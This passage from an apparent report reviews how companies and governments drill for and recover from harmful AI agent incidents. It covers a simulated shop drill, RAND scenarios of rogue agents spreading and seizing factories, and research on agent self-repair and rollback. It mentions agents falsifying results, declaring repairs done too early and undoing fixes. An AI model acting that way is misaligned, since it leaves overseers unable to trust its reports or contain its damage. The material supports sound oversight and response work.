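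The organisers have planted four leftovers: the scheduled job, a spare key with the same name as the agent's, a misleading note in the agent's memory and a batch of courier bookings waiting to go out. Six invented customers make legitimate address changes during the morning. Two harmless events, a bulk newsletter update and a complaint about a late parcel, test whether the team overreacts.

| Time | Event or inject | Response |
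|---|---|---|
| 10:09 | A customer reports a stranger's address on her order | An employee tells the duty engineer |
| 10:12 | | She finds the pattern in the database log and recognises a possible incident |
| 10:13 | The agent reports that it corrected one address | She relies on the database log instead |
| 10:15 | | She orders a stop |
| 10:16 | The stop button reports success but does nothing | She notices at 10:20 and blocks the agent at the gateway at 10:21 |
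| 10:22 | The job is still running, and the operations manager doesn't answer | She reaches his deputy and revokes the key at 10:29 |
| 10:30 | The courier agent is still using the wrong addresses | An employee notices, and the engineer stops it at 10:41 |
| 10:50 | The gateway log arrives with ten minutes missing | The team notes the gap and uses the database log |
| 12:20 | | The team reports that the data is correct |
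| 12:50 | An observer has found two errors | The team has corrected both |

The observers fill in a score sheet with targets and counting rules that the organisers wrote beforehand.

| Measure | What the observers count | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first wrong address until a person recognises a possible incident | 10 minutes | 12 minutes, missed |
| Time to decide | From recognition until someone with authority orders a stop | 5 minutes | 3 minutes, met |
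| Key revoked | From recognition until the database refuses the key | 10 minutes | 17 minutes, missed |
| Time to stop | From the first wrong address until all harmful activity has ended, including the second agent's | 20 minutes | 41 minutes, missed |
| Time to restore | From the end of the activity until an observer finds the records correct | 3 hours | 2 hours 9 minutes, met |
| Search for leftovers | Planted items the team found | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4, missed |
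| Accuracy of the restored data | Wrong addresses corrected, and genuine changes kept, when the team reported success | 44 of 44, and 6 of 6 | 44 of 44, and 4 of 6, missed |
| False alarms | Harmless events that led the team to stop something | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2, met |

The team met three of the eight targets, but that total is not very informative. The team missed one leftover, a note in the agent's memory that could have caused the same problem again on the day the agent returned. An average would give that miss no more weight than noticing the problem two minutes late.

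The times are more useful when the shop breaks them down. Of the 41 minutes before everything stopped, the team spent 12 noticing the problem, 3 deciding what to do and 26 finding methods that worked. Faster decisions would have saved at most 3 minutes. The shop should rewrite its plan to put revoking the key first, and add the courier agent to the checklist.

The two errors in the data came from the restoration, when the team reverted every address that had changed since 10:00, including two that customers had changed themselves. Counting only repaired addresses would have given a perfect score. Stopping the clock at 12:20, when the team thought it had finished, would have understated the time to restore by half an hour.

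One morning is too short to judge how often the monitor raises false alarms. The shop could run it on several weeks of ordinary logs and count how often it would have paged the engineer unnecessarily.

### What a run of passes proves

Suppose the shop fixes these faults and then passes ten drills in a row. If its response had a fixed chance *p* of failing each drill, the chance of passing all ten would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 26%. Ten straight passes therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

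Jose (2023), writing about quality control, gives the formula *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), where *n* is the number of passes without a failure needed to show reliability *R* with confidence *C*. Setting both to 95% gives 59 passes.

| Passes without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
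| 299 | 1% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But short runs of drills often don't expose a weak team. A team that fails a fifth of its drills has about an even chance of passing three in a row.

Surgeons face the same problem when a new technique has caused no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends dividing three by the number of cases, a shortcut the statistician Hanley published in 1983. This gives 30% for ten cases, which is slightly too high, and almost exactly 5% for 59. The problem is common enough in industry that ASTM published a standard method for it, *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009).

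At one drill every three months, 59 passes would take the shop almost 15 years. A single failure would raise the number of drills needed to 93. The shop's staff and agent would change long before then, so the early results would be weak evidence of how well it currently responds.

Automating part of the response makes it possible to complete 59 trials much sooner. A program could restore the database to a spare server every night, check the result, and reach 59 in two months. However, the formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real incidents. Fifty-nine restorations of one database by one program are good evidence about that program, but they don't show that an engineer would find a note in an agent's memory. Repeating one scenario in all 59 drills has a similar limitation, because a kind of incident that the organisers never stage can't lower the score.

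A failure is much more informative than a pass. After one bad morning, the shop had several specific things to repair and could see that they mattered without any statistics.

### Rehearsed answers, known dates and friendly scoring

Players who know the answers can pass without being ready. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), part of a package for running tabletop exercises, carries a warning on its cover against giving it to players. The consultancy's scenarios, injects and scoring questions are on a public website. They are good teaching material, but a team that wants a fair test should change the facts. Reusing a scenario has the same drawback, since the shop's engineer will look for a scheduled job first next time. Hiding the leftover in a mail rule or another program instead would test whether she can search for it.

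Announcing a drill's date distorts detection times more than recovery times. Restoring a database takes about as long whether or not people expect it, although someone may have checked the backups the day before. The shop's 12-minute detection time is probably shorter than it would be in a real incident, because everyone was waiting for something to go wrong. A company can announce the month but not the day, or test detection separately with an unannounced drill.

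A team that scores itself can improve its results without cheating, for instance by stopping the clock when the agent goes offline instead of when the damage ends. Synergetic Solutions' questions leave similar room for interpretation. One is whether the team named an incident lead "early", which is useful to discuss but too vague to score well.

Written counting rules, times taken from system logs and an outside observer all leave a team much less room to score its own drill generously. FEMA recommends evaluators with expertise in what they are watching, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend partnering with independent auditors and evaluators. A small company might exchange observers with another company that runs a similar agent. The observer should choose the scenario as well as score the drill, because a team that chooses its own scenario can pass by picking an easy one.

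## What exercises have found and whether drills improve response

In most published exercises about AI, officials and experts advise on a simulated national crisis. These exercises can reveal what a government lacks, but organisers seldom measure how well participants respond. The published accounts also don't describe a company practising how to stop its own agent. Some of the best evidence on whether drills improve real performance comes from maternity wards, where the results are mixed.

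### Exercises with published results

In June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, responding to a simulated incident in a system that used AI. CISA did not say what the incident was. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, Clayton Romans of CISA said the exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact at each other's organizations. This result is modest but useful. Two years later, OpenAI and Hugging Face took four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure to connect their investigations.

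CISA used a second exercise to test a draft playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. AI companies took part, as did critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims of both exercises but not which parts of the draft failed, so outsiders can't tell what the test improved.

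The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held on 8 April 2025 alongside a conference in Washington. Participants played US agencies such as the CIA and foreign governments such as China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, and then signs of foreign interference. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was no plan or manual for any of these events and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one.

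The institute (IST) concluded at the time that current ways of responding to crises "may not be equipped" for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. In August 2026, IST wrote more firmly that this exercise and another in June 2025 had shown that monitoring and response lag well behind what AI models can do. The incidents of that summer support the firmer claim, but a role-play at a conference is weak evidence for it, because nobody there was operating a monitoring system.

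RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations in a series called Day After AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which some define as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In a typical session, 10 to 16 people play senior officials for two hours without preparation. They discuss a crisis, receive news that usually makes it worse, and discuss it again.

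In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe running the most relevant scenario four times. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

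The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. The duty engineer at the invented online shop made the same kind of choice when she stopped the agent before she knew why accounts were disappearing.

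In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and private companies owned many of them. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since software controls might be compromised too.

Two other scenarios had less to do with stopping an agent. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and a US company then says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. The players had to judge whether such technical claims were true. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, in which players gave the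 highest priority to better surveillance for new diseases.

RAND also ran table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior officials played cabinet ministers dealing with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. The ministers' government had funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so putting pressure on the first developer no longer helped much.

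| Exercise | Runs and participants | Length | Published basis for the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | One run, more than 50 people | Four hours | Participants' comments, no scores |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | One run | Not given | Organisers' conclusions and a participant's comment |
| Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues | Four runs, 50 people | Two hours each | Notes of the discussion, reviewed by analysts who had watched |
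| Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues | Six runs | Two hours each | Players' discussions and decisions |
| Viral Uplift, Shenk and colleagues | Ten runs, 119 people | Two hours each | Players' judgements and recommendations |
| European sessions, Shamir and colleagues | Three runs, 15 to 20 officials each | Two rounds | Issues and priorities from the discussions |

RAND's note-takers recorded what players in these exercises talked about and what they wished they had. Players didn't have to meet any target, such as stopping the AI within a set time. The notes can therefore identify needs, but they can't show whether a group responded well or would do better next time.

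Who the players are also affects how much the results show about governments. Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. One run had nine junior analysts and one official.

### Problems that came up repeatedly

Players often couldn't tell how serious the situation was. In the European sessions, officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding. They wanted governments to agree on the thresholds beforehand. Viral Uplift also covered escalation thresholds, but for conflict between states. OpenAI's staff had a similar difficulty on 27 June 2026, when they let the test continue after a suspicious scan.

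A company can set its thresholds more easily than a government can, because it can count events such as deletions and act on the count without first having to agree on what it means.

The players also depended on information from the organisation that had caused the problem. The European officials had no independent way to assess FlowGPT, so they relied on its developer's account, which might have been biased. The players in Two Moonshots had to weigh a company's claim to have built AGI. A business that buys an agent would be in a similar position if only the vendor could read the agent's full log.

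The evidence on unclear authority is thinner. Players in Robot Insurgency didn't know how the government could get private companies to switch off their machines, and two of the groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. In Europe, acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. Both problems partly concern who would lose out from a shutdown, and the same question also caused the delay at the invented shop.

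Some of this agreement comes from the design of the exercises. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first round of Robot Insurgency, so it isn't surprising that players asked for better ways to identify attackers. RAND also used much the same format in all four of its scenarios. The findings are more convincing where the same problems have occurred in real incidents, as with OpenAI's misjudged alert.

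Other findings apply only to the scenario that produced them. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency requested a private line to Beijing, but that would not help a company whose agent had deleted its database, and neither would disease surveillance.

### Exercises by armed forces and AI companies in 2026

In May 2026, the US Army met executives from 14 technology companies for an exercise set during a Pacific crisis in 2027. In the scenario, an enemy used AI to launch attacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026) describes a seminar in which each executive suggested how to handle the conflict and officers asked questions.

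Afterwards, the Army began to consider giving its own defensive agents more autonomy, especially in wartime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads its cyber command, said his staff probably needed to define how much risk to accept from agents in different situations. It is sensible to do this before a war, but the scenario assumed attacks too fast for people to respond to, which already favoured more autonomy, and the advice came from an industry that sells AI tools.

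An exercise of this kind also can't show what would happen if a defensive agent made a mistake, such as cutting off a friendly network that it mistook for a compromised one. The Army would need to know how quickly a unit could notice the mistake, stop the agent and reconnect the network. The two cyber defence units where it plans to try some of the tools would be a good place to measure this.

NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in Estonia also used AI agents in 2026, to support training in offensive operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). Such training is different from practising how to stop one's own agent.

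AI companies also hold exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately worked through what might follow a catastrophe caused by AI. The work focuses mainly on preparing members of Congress for the laws they might consider afterwards. OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. It is unknown whether either company's exercises include finding and shutting down every copy of its agents, a task that took OpenAI ten days in July.

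The closest published match to an ordinary agent incident is Synergetic Solutions' tabletop exercise about Harbor, a support agent that changes the wrong customers' records. It is a script for others to use and includes no results from any team. Gruetzemacher notes that research on losing control of AI has concentrated on prevention, with very little on what to do afterwards, which may partly explain this gap. Companies also have little reason to publish a drill that went badly.

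### Evidence from hospitals, disasters and cybersecurity

A drill can expose faults for people to fix, as the drill at the invented shop did. Showing that practice improves people's performance in a real emergency is harder, because it requires comparing people who have practised with people who haven't.

Maternity wards are a good place to test whether drills improve response, since they see enough emergencies to measure results. *Does training in obstetric emergencies improve neonatal outcome?* (Draycott, Sibanda and colleagues, 2006) covers 19,460 births between 1998 and 2003 at a Bristol hospital that introduced regular emergency training for its midwives and doctors in 2000. After the training began, the rate of brain injury from lack of oxygen fell from 27.3 to 13.6 per 10,000 births, and the rate of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth also fell by about half.

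These outcomes are important, but the study compares one hospital's results with its own earlier results, so other improvements in care during those years could explain some of the change.

In a stronger test, Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues (2017), in *Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome*, randomly assigned 24 Dutch maternity units either to send teams for a day of training at a simulation centre or to carry on as usual. Among the 28,657 women studied, the combined rate of serious complications over the following year was the same in both groups. The odds ratio was 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.3, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

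Injuries from shoulder dystocia did become less common in the trained units. In this complication, the baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head is born, and staff have a few minutes to free it with a known series of movements. The odds of injury were about half as high in the trained units, but the confidence interval ran from 0.25 to 0.99 and this was one of several outcomes, so the result could be chance. However, a separate study that Draycott and colleagues published in 2008 found that such injuries at the Bristol hospital fell from 9.3% of shoulder dystocia cases to 2.3% after its training.

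Drills may therefore help most when the right response is a short, fixed procedure that people rarely get to use. How the training was organised may also matter, since Bristol staff trained repeatedly in their own hospital while the Dutch teams had a single day elsewhere. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether this affected the results.

The trained Dutch units also used invasive treatments for severe bleeding more than twice as often, which might have been better care or unnecessary treatment. Similarly, a team that has practised stopping agents might stop them too readily, so a study of drills should count false alarms.

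The evidence from disaster management is weaker because disasters are rare and no two are alike. *Effectiveness of hospital staff mass-casualty incident training methods* (Hsu, Jenckes and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 21 studies of how hospitals prepare staff for large numbers of casualties. Drills helped staff become familiar with procedures and helped hospitals find problems in their plans. But most of the studies had serious weaknesses, and the review could not draw firm conclusions about which training worked. Familiarity with a plan is useful, but it does not show that more patients survive. Participants' confidence is even weaker evidence, because an easy drill can make an unprepared team feel ready.

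Some of the best controlled evidence in cybersecurity concerns phishing, in which an attacker tries to trick someone into clicking a harmful link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a US health system. The employees received ten simulated phishing emails over eight months, and those who clicked received different kinds of training or none. Trained employees failed the simulations only about 2 percentage points less often than untrained employees.

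That result is a reason not to assume that regular practice changes behaviour, but it applies only loosely to incident response. Following a plan after an alarm is a different task from recognising one deceptive email among hundreds of honest ones while busy with other work. The email task is closer to that of the employee at the shop, who has to realise that a complaint about a missing account could be the first sign of an incident.

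### What carries over to agent incidents

The maternity results carry over best to steps such as blocking an agent's traffic, revoking its key and calling a deputy, because these are short procedures that staff seldom use. An engineer who has revoked the real key several times will probably do it faster in an emergency. This is a reasonable inference from maternity care, but no controlled study of agent incidents confirms it.

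Agent incidents can also unfold much faster than medical emergencies. A midwife has minutes to free a baby's shoulder, but nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Practice at stopping an agent therefore helps only in longer incidents, such as the UK AI Security Institute's.

A company that has only one or two incidents a year can't learn much from them about whether drills help. Researchers could recruit many companies and randomly assign half to hold functional drills while the other half only read their plans. Three months later, both groups would face the same unannounced drill with a new scenario. Outside observers would record how long each company took to stop the agent, how accurately it restored its data, and any false alarms.

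Such a trial would not need to be very large. If half of undrilled teams and a fifth of drilled teams failed to stop the agent within 20 minutes, a trial with about 39 teams in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An agent vendor could recruit 78 teams from among its customers. Smith and colleagues at RAND propose something similar for governments. They suggest repeating Robot Insurgency with players who have a prepared plan or a quick way to identify the attacker, to see whether these help. RAND would also need a measure of performance to make that comparison informative.

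Even a clear result would go out of date, because an agent may behave differently after each change of model, whereas shoulder dystocia is the same emergency every year. Practice in revoking a key or restoring a database should stay relevant until the company's own systems change, but recognising that an agent has gone wrong depends on how the agent behaves. A team that has learned to look for scheduled jobs may miss a new model that leaves instructions for other agents or falsifies its results. After a model update, the company should therefore practise detection again with unfamiliar behaviour, even if it restored the database successfully the week before.

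## Experiments on agents that detect, undo and repair harm

An agent can delete a database in seconds, but even an engineer who has practised revoking a key needs minutes to do it. Researchers have therefore tried to build the response into the agent or the software around it. The results depend heavily on how much help the agent gets. In one experiment, agents repaired more than 90% of the fixable incidents because someone had already written down what to look for and what to do. In another, which used different errors and a stricter test, the best model working without help fully recovered from about one error in six.

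### AIR, which checks after every step

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes what it calls the first incident response framework for agents built on language models. Developers write rules, each with a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident in ordinary English, and a remedy that explains what to do about it. In one rule, the trigger is the tool that runs code, the check is whether a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no others remain.

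AIR then works as a loop:

1. The agent plans a step, uses a tool and reads the result.
2. AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches that tool.
3. The agent inspects the system and decides whether any of these rules describes what has just happened. If none does, it continues with its task.
4. If one does, the agent follows the remedy, first stopping the harm and then restoring a safe state.
5. AIR ends the original task.
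6. The agent writes a new rule describing the kind of plan that led to the incident. From then on, AIR blocks any plan that matches.

Xiao and colleagues call the last step eradication, but it only prevents a repeat. The loop doesn't search for leftovers, such as scheduled jobs, unless a remedy mentions them.

At the invented online shop, an AIR rule could have checked after every database change whether a request to correct an address had led to a deletion. That would probably have caught the merge within seconds and saved most of the 152 accounts, but not the first two, because AIR checks a step only after the agent has completed it. At PocketOS, where a single command deleted everything, AIR could only have helped with the aftermath.

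The researchers tested three agents, all running on GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one acted in a simulated home and one used a web browser. The tasks came from existing safety tests and led the agents into trouble, for example by having one pour coffee over a television that was switched on. Many tasks caused no incident because the agent refused or wasn't capable enough. These totals add up the published results for each kind of risk:

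| Agent | Tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 | 535 (94%) |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The code agent's perfect repair score covers only 7 of its 25 kinds of risk. The researchers did not score repair for the other 18, which included deleting files and posting them online, because they considered the damage irreversible. Those 18 accounted for 445 of the 567 incidents.

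The researchers also wrote the rules from the safety tests' own descriptions of the risks, so they knew in advance which risks would be tested. When GPT-5, which had also seen sample tasks, wrote the rules instead, detection ranged from 85% for the code agent to 96% for the household agent. Some of GPT-5's remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file when no copy existed.

Xiao and colleagues found no other system to compare with AIR, so they removed the written remedies from its rules and let the agent work out each repair itself. The success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the household tests and from 98% to 77% in the browser tests, and repairs took about 30% longer. The 98% appears to leave out three browser incidents that AIR failed to detect.

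A check took 7 to 12 seconds on average and a repair 11 to 26 seconds, far faster than the shop's engineer. The checks also slowed harmless work by 40% or more. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35, so AIR had fewer chances to raise one. Even taken at face value, this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%. At that rate, a shop that handles a thousand requests a day could have 35 conversations interrupted daily.

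To test whether the new rules prevented repeats, the researchers ran the same sample of tasks three times. The code agent caused 54 incidents in 100 tasks in the first round, 6 in the second and none in the third. This is good evidence that AIR can stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but weaker evidence that it can prevent unfamiliar ones. The researchers also didn't count how many harmless plans the new rules blocked, so a rule that blocked every plan would have scored perfectly.

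### Repair without a written rule

Agents do much worse when they have to notice their own errors. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated phone, banking and personal apps, among other systems. In one case, an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line. The system reported success, as it usually does after this kind of error, so nothing alerted the agent.

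The researchers restored each system to the moment just after the error and had up to 12 models continue from there. A model received either no help, a notice that something had gone wrong, the location of the error, or a repair plan. To recover fully, the model had to fix the error, leave protected data undamaged, and finish the task. If the test included a simulated customer, the model also had to tell the customer about the error.

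The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a plan. The averages for all models were 2% and 5%. These figures include errors that can't be fixed, which lowers them. The researchers had demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and couldn't determine whether the rest were fixable. Even on fixable errors, the best model recovered only 54% of the time with a plan in the two test suites run on all 12 models.

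For most models, learning that an error existed, or even where it was, made almost no difference. A plan helped, which agrees with the AIR result. But the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because AIR ends the task after a repair, while these models also had to finish the task.

Task completion is a poor measure of recovery. In the personal apps, 84 runs passed the test's check for a completed task, but 40 of them left the original error in place, which in some runs was a duplicate payment. A company that monitors only completed tasks would count all 40 as successes.

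Without a plan, most models also rarely told the simulated customer about the errors. GPT-6.1-sol did so in 74% of its phone and banking runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%. In one suite, models fixed the error with the help of a plan in 84 runs, but later undid the fix in 13 of them. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test with 20 repair tasks on computer systems, likewise lists short-lived repairs and premature declarations of success among the common failures. Someone should therefore check a repair again after the agent resumes work.

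### Choosing between possible repairs

An agent can often repair the same harm in several ways. If it has installed a malicious update, it could disconnect the computer, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and replace every password. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which repairs people prefer and whether an agent can learn to choose them.

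First, 20 people with programming skills compared pairs of repair plans and explained their choices. From the explanations, the researchers drew up eight dimensions, each with a score from 1 to 5:

| Dimension | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The plan deals with all the harm |
| Focus | It targets the main problem without overreaching |
| Likelihood of success | It will probably work |
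| Speed | Someone can carry out the whole plan quickly |
| Long-term resolution | It prevents a repeat |
| Side harms | It avoids causing new harm |
| Communication | It explains the problem and the repair well |
| Autonomy | It respects the user's choices |

Then 230 people scored 1,130 pairs of plans and picked the better one from each. They generally preferred fast, narrow plans to thorough ones. Their priorities also depended on the setting. Communication and the user's choices mattered more when the agent supported people's mental health, for instance, and speed mattered more when it directed city traffic.

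The preference for narrow plans is risky in a real incident. The raters had read a description of what the agent had done and the consequences, so they could judge how much repair was necessary. The shop's engineer didn't know about the scheduled job. A narrow plan to restore the deleted accounts would have made sense given what she knew, but the job would have kept deleting more accounts.

The raters also disagreed with each other. On the 130 pairs rated by two people, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to real differences in values, though some plans may have been hard to tell apart. Either way, a company should set its own priorities for serious incidents instead of relying on an average preference.

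In the experiment, the system generated ten repair plans for each incident and ranked them in one of two ways. In the first, GPT-4.1 compared the plans in pairs using the eight dimensions, and the plan with the most wins ranked first. In the second, a much smaller model, which the researchers had trained on the 1,130 human choices, scored each plan. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then carried out the top plan.

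The researchers tested this on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. Each task begins after the harm has happened and allows the agent 15 or 50 steps. In one, the agent has posted confidential employee data in a public chat channel. Human judges watched pairs of complete attempts and chose the better one, and the researchers converted these choices into ratings like those in chess. The trained ranking scored 120 points more than the unaided agent, so judges would prefer it about 67% of the time. The ranking by GPT-4.1 scored 75 points more than the unaided agent and would be preferred about 61% of the time.

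The small model's lead suggests that people's choices contain information that a written list of criteria misses. But an agent can win a comparison just by failing less badly, so the ratings don't measure how much of the harm it repaired. The study also assumes that something else has already detected the harm, and SecondChance suggests that detection is a large part of the difficulty.

### Undo, checkpoints and transactions

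A system can also save what it needs to reverse an agent's changes, so that the agent doesn't have to invent a repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer could undo effects on the outside world, such as a payment.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems and can undo their own failed attempts. STRATUS borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, in which either a whole set of changes takes effect or none of it does. Before an attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system and calculates how bad the fault is:

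severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive numbers that set how much each problem counts. STRATUS then runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the severity. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent. In one example, severity starts at 15, a faulty update raises it to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. The system therefore can't end up worse than it started by this measure.

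That guarantee assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. To help meet the first assumption, STRATUS rejects actions it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is not always possible, especially when an action affects something outside the system.

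STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents in two sets of tests, and its developers consider the ability to undo a failed attempt and try again key to fixing complex faults. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) later tested STRATUS and two coding agents on 90 more realistic problems. Success rates ranged from 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and model. The agents handled faults in applications well but did much worse on faults in other layers, such as the operating system or hardware. The two studies share several authors, so an independent test would be useful.

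STRATUS wouldn't have helped the shop, though. The database was healthy when the agent deleted the customers' accounts, and no alert went off, so severity would have stayed the same and STRATUS wouldn't have undone the deletions. An undo system for business records needs a measure of harm that includes wrong data, such as the number of accounts deleted during a conversation about an address.

Undoing an agent's actions can be almost instant. In *Cordon* (2026), another transaction system for agents, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials with scripted failures. Cordon also holds outgoing actions in a queue until it has checked the whole sequence, so it can cancel a bad message before anyone receives it. The shop could do the same with courier bookings, though this would delay them slightly.

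Restoring an earlier state can cause new harm if some actions have already affected outside systems. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent may resend a request in slightly different form after a restore, and the receiving system may treat it as new. A shop could then pay a supplier twice, for example.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem, in which an action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. Two small models completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Simply retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

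The best solution was outside the agent, in the receiving system, which can recognise and ignore a repeated request if each request carries a unique key. In the three of the 12 tasks where systems supported such keys, the agents always recovered without duplicating anything. Railway's fix after the PocketOS incident was also outside the agent.

Little of this evidence comes from companies' live systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), which reviews research on reliability, found only one study of agent applications in live use. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change the systems.

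### Blocked, repaired, and repaired everywhere

Repairing a damaged item can still leave copies of the error elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 683 papers, mainly on agents that update their own memory, skills or tools as they work. It distinguishes three outcomes that could easily be confused in a report of a successful response: blocking a harmful event, repairing the damaged item, and repairing everything derived from that item.

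Suppose the shop's agent records a delivery of 500 lamps when only 50 arrived. Three later reports use that record. The stock report lists 500 lamps, the supplier review credits the supplier with a complete delivery, and a list of active suppliers shows only that the supplier delivered something in March.

| Outcome | What the shop has done | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Event blocked | Stopped the agent from recording deliveries without a signed note | The record and two reports |
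| Record repaired | Changed 500 to 50 as well | Two reports |
| Everything derived repaired | Corrected those two reports too | Nothing that anyone has found |

After the second step, the shop might close the incident. But if the agent that orders stock reads the stock report, it won't order more lamps, and the shop will run out. The list of active suppliers needs no correction because it is still accurate.

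In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant that stored conclusions drawn from earlier facts. When the researchers corrected a false fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of later questions correctly. After they removed the conclusion, it answered 99.6% correctly.

In an experiment with simple yes-or-no facts and fixed rules, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong. When a model recorded just the facts that mattered to each conclusion, the system found 95% to 100% of the wrong ones, even when the records covered only half the links. That would save a lot of work, but the origins of a sentence in a business report are harder to trace.

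*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes a more cautious approach: withdrawing everything derived from a faulty memory and restoring items after repairing them. The shop could similarly mark all three reports as unreliable as soon as it found the false record, then check them one by one. That would inconvenience people who needed the supplier list, but it would keep the ordering agent from relying on the stock report in the meantime.

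Nobody can be sure they have found every copy of the stock figure, because someone may have pasted it into an email or a spreadsheet. In their survey, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend stating which derived items the responders repaired and tested, and which they could not reach. They found little research that tests this kind of repair. AIR doesn't routinely trace copies, and most of the fixable errors in SecondChance affected only one field or had one effect.

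### What the experiments leave untested

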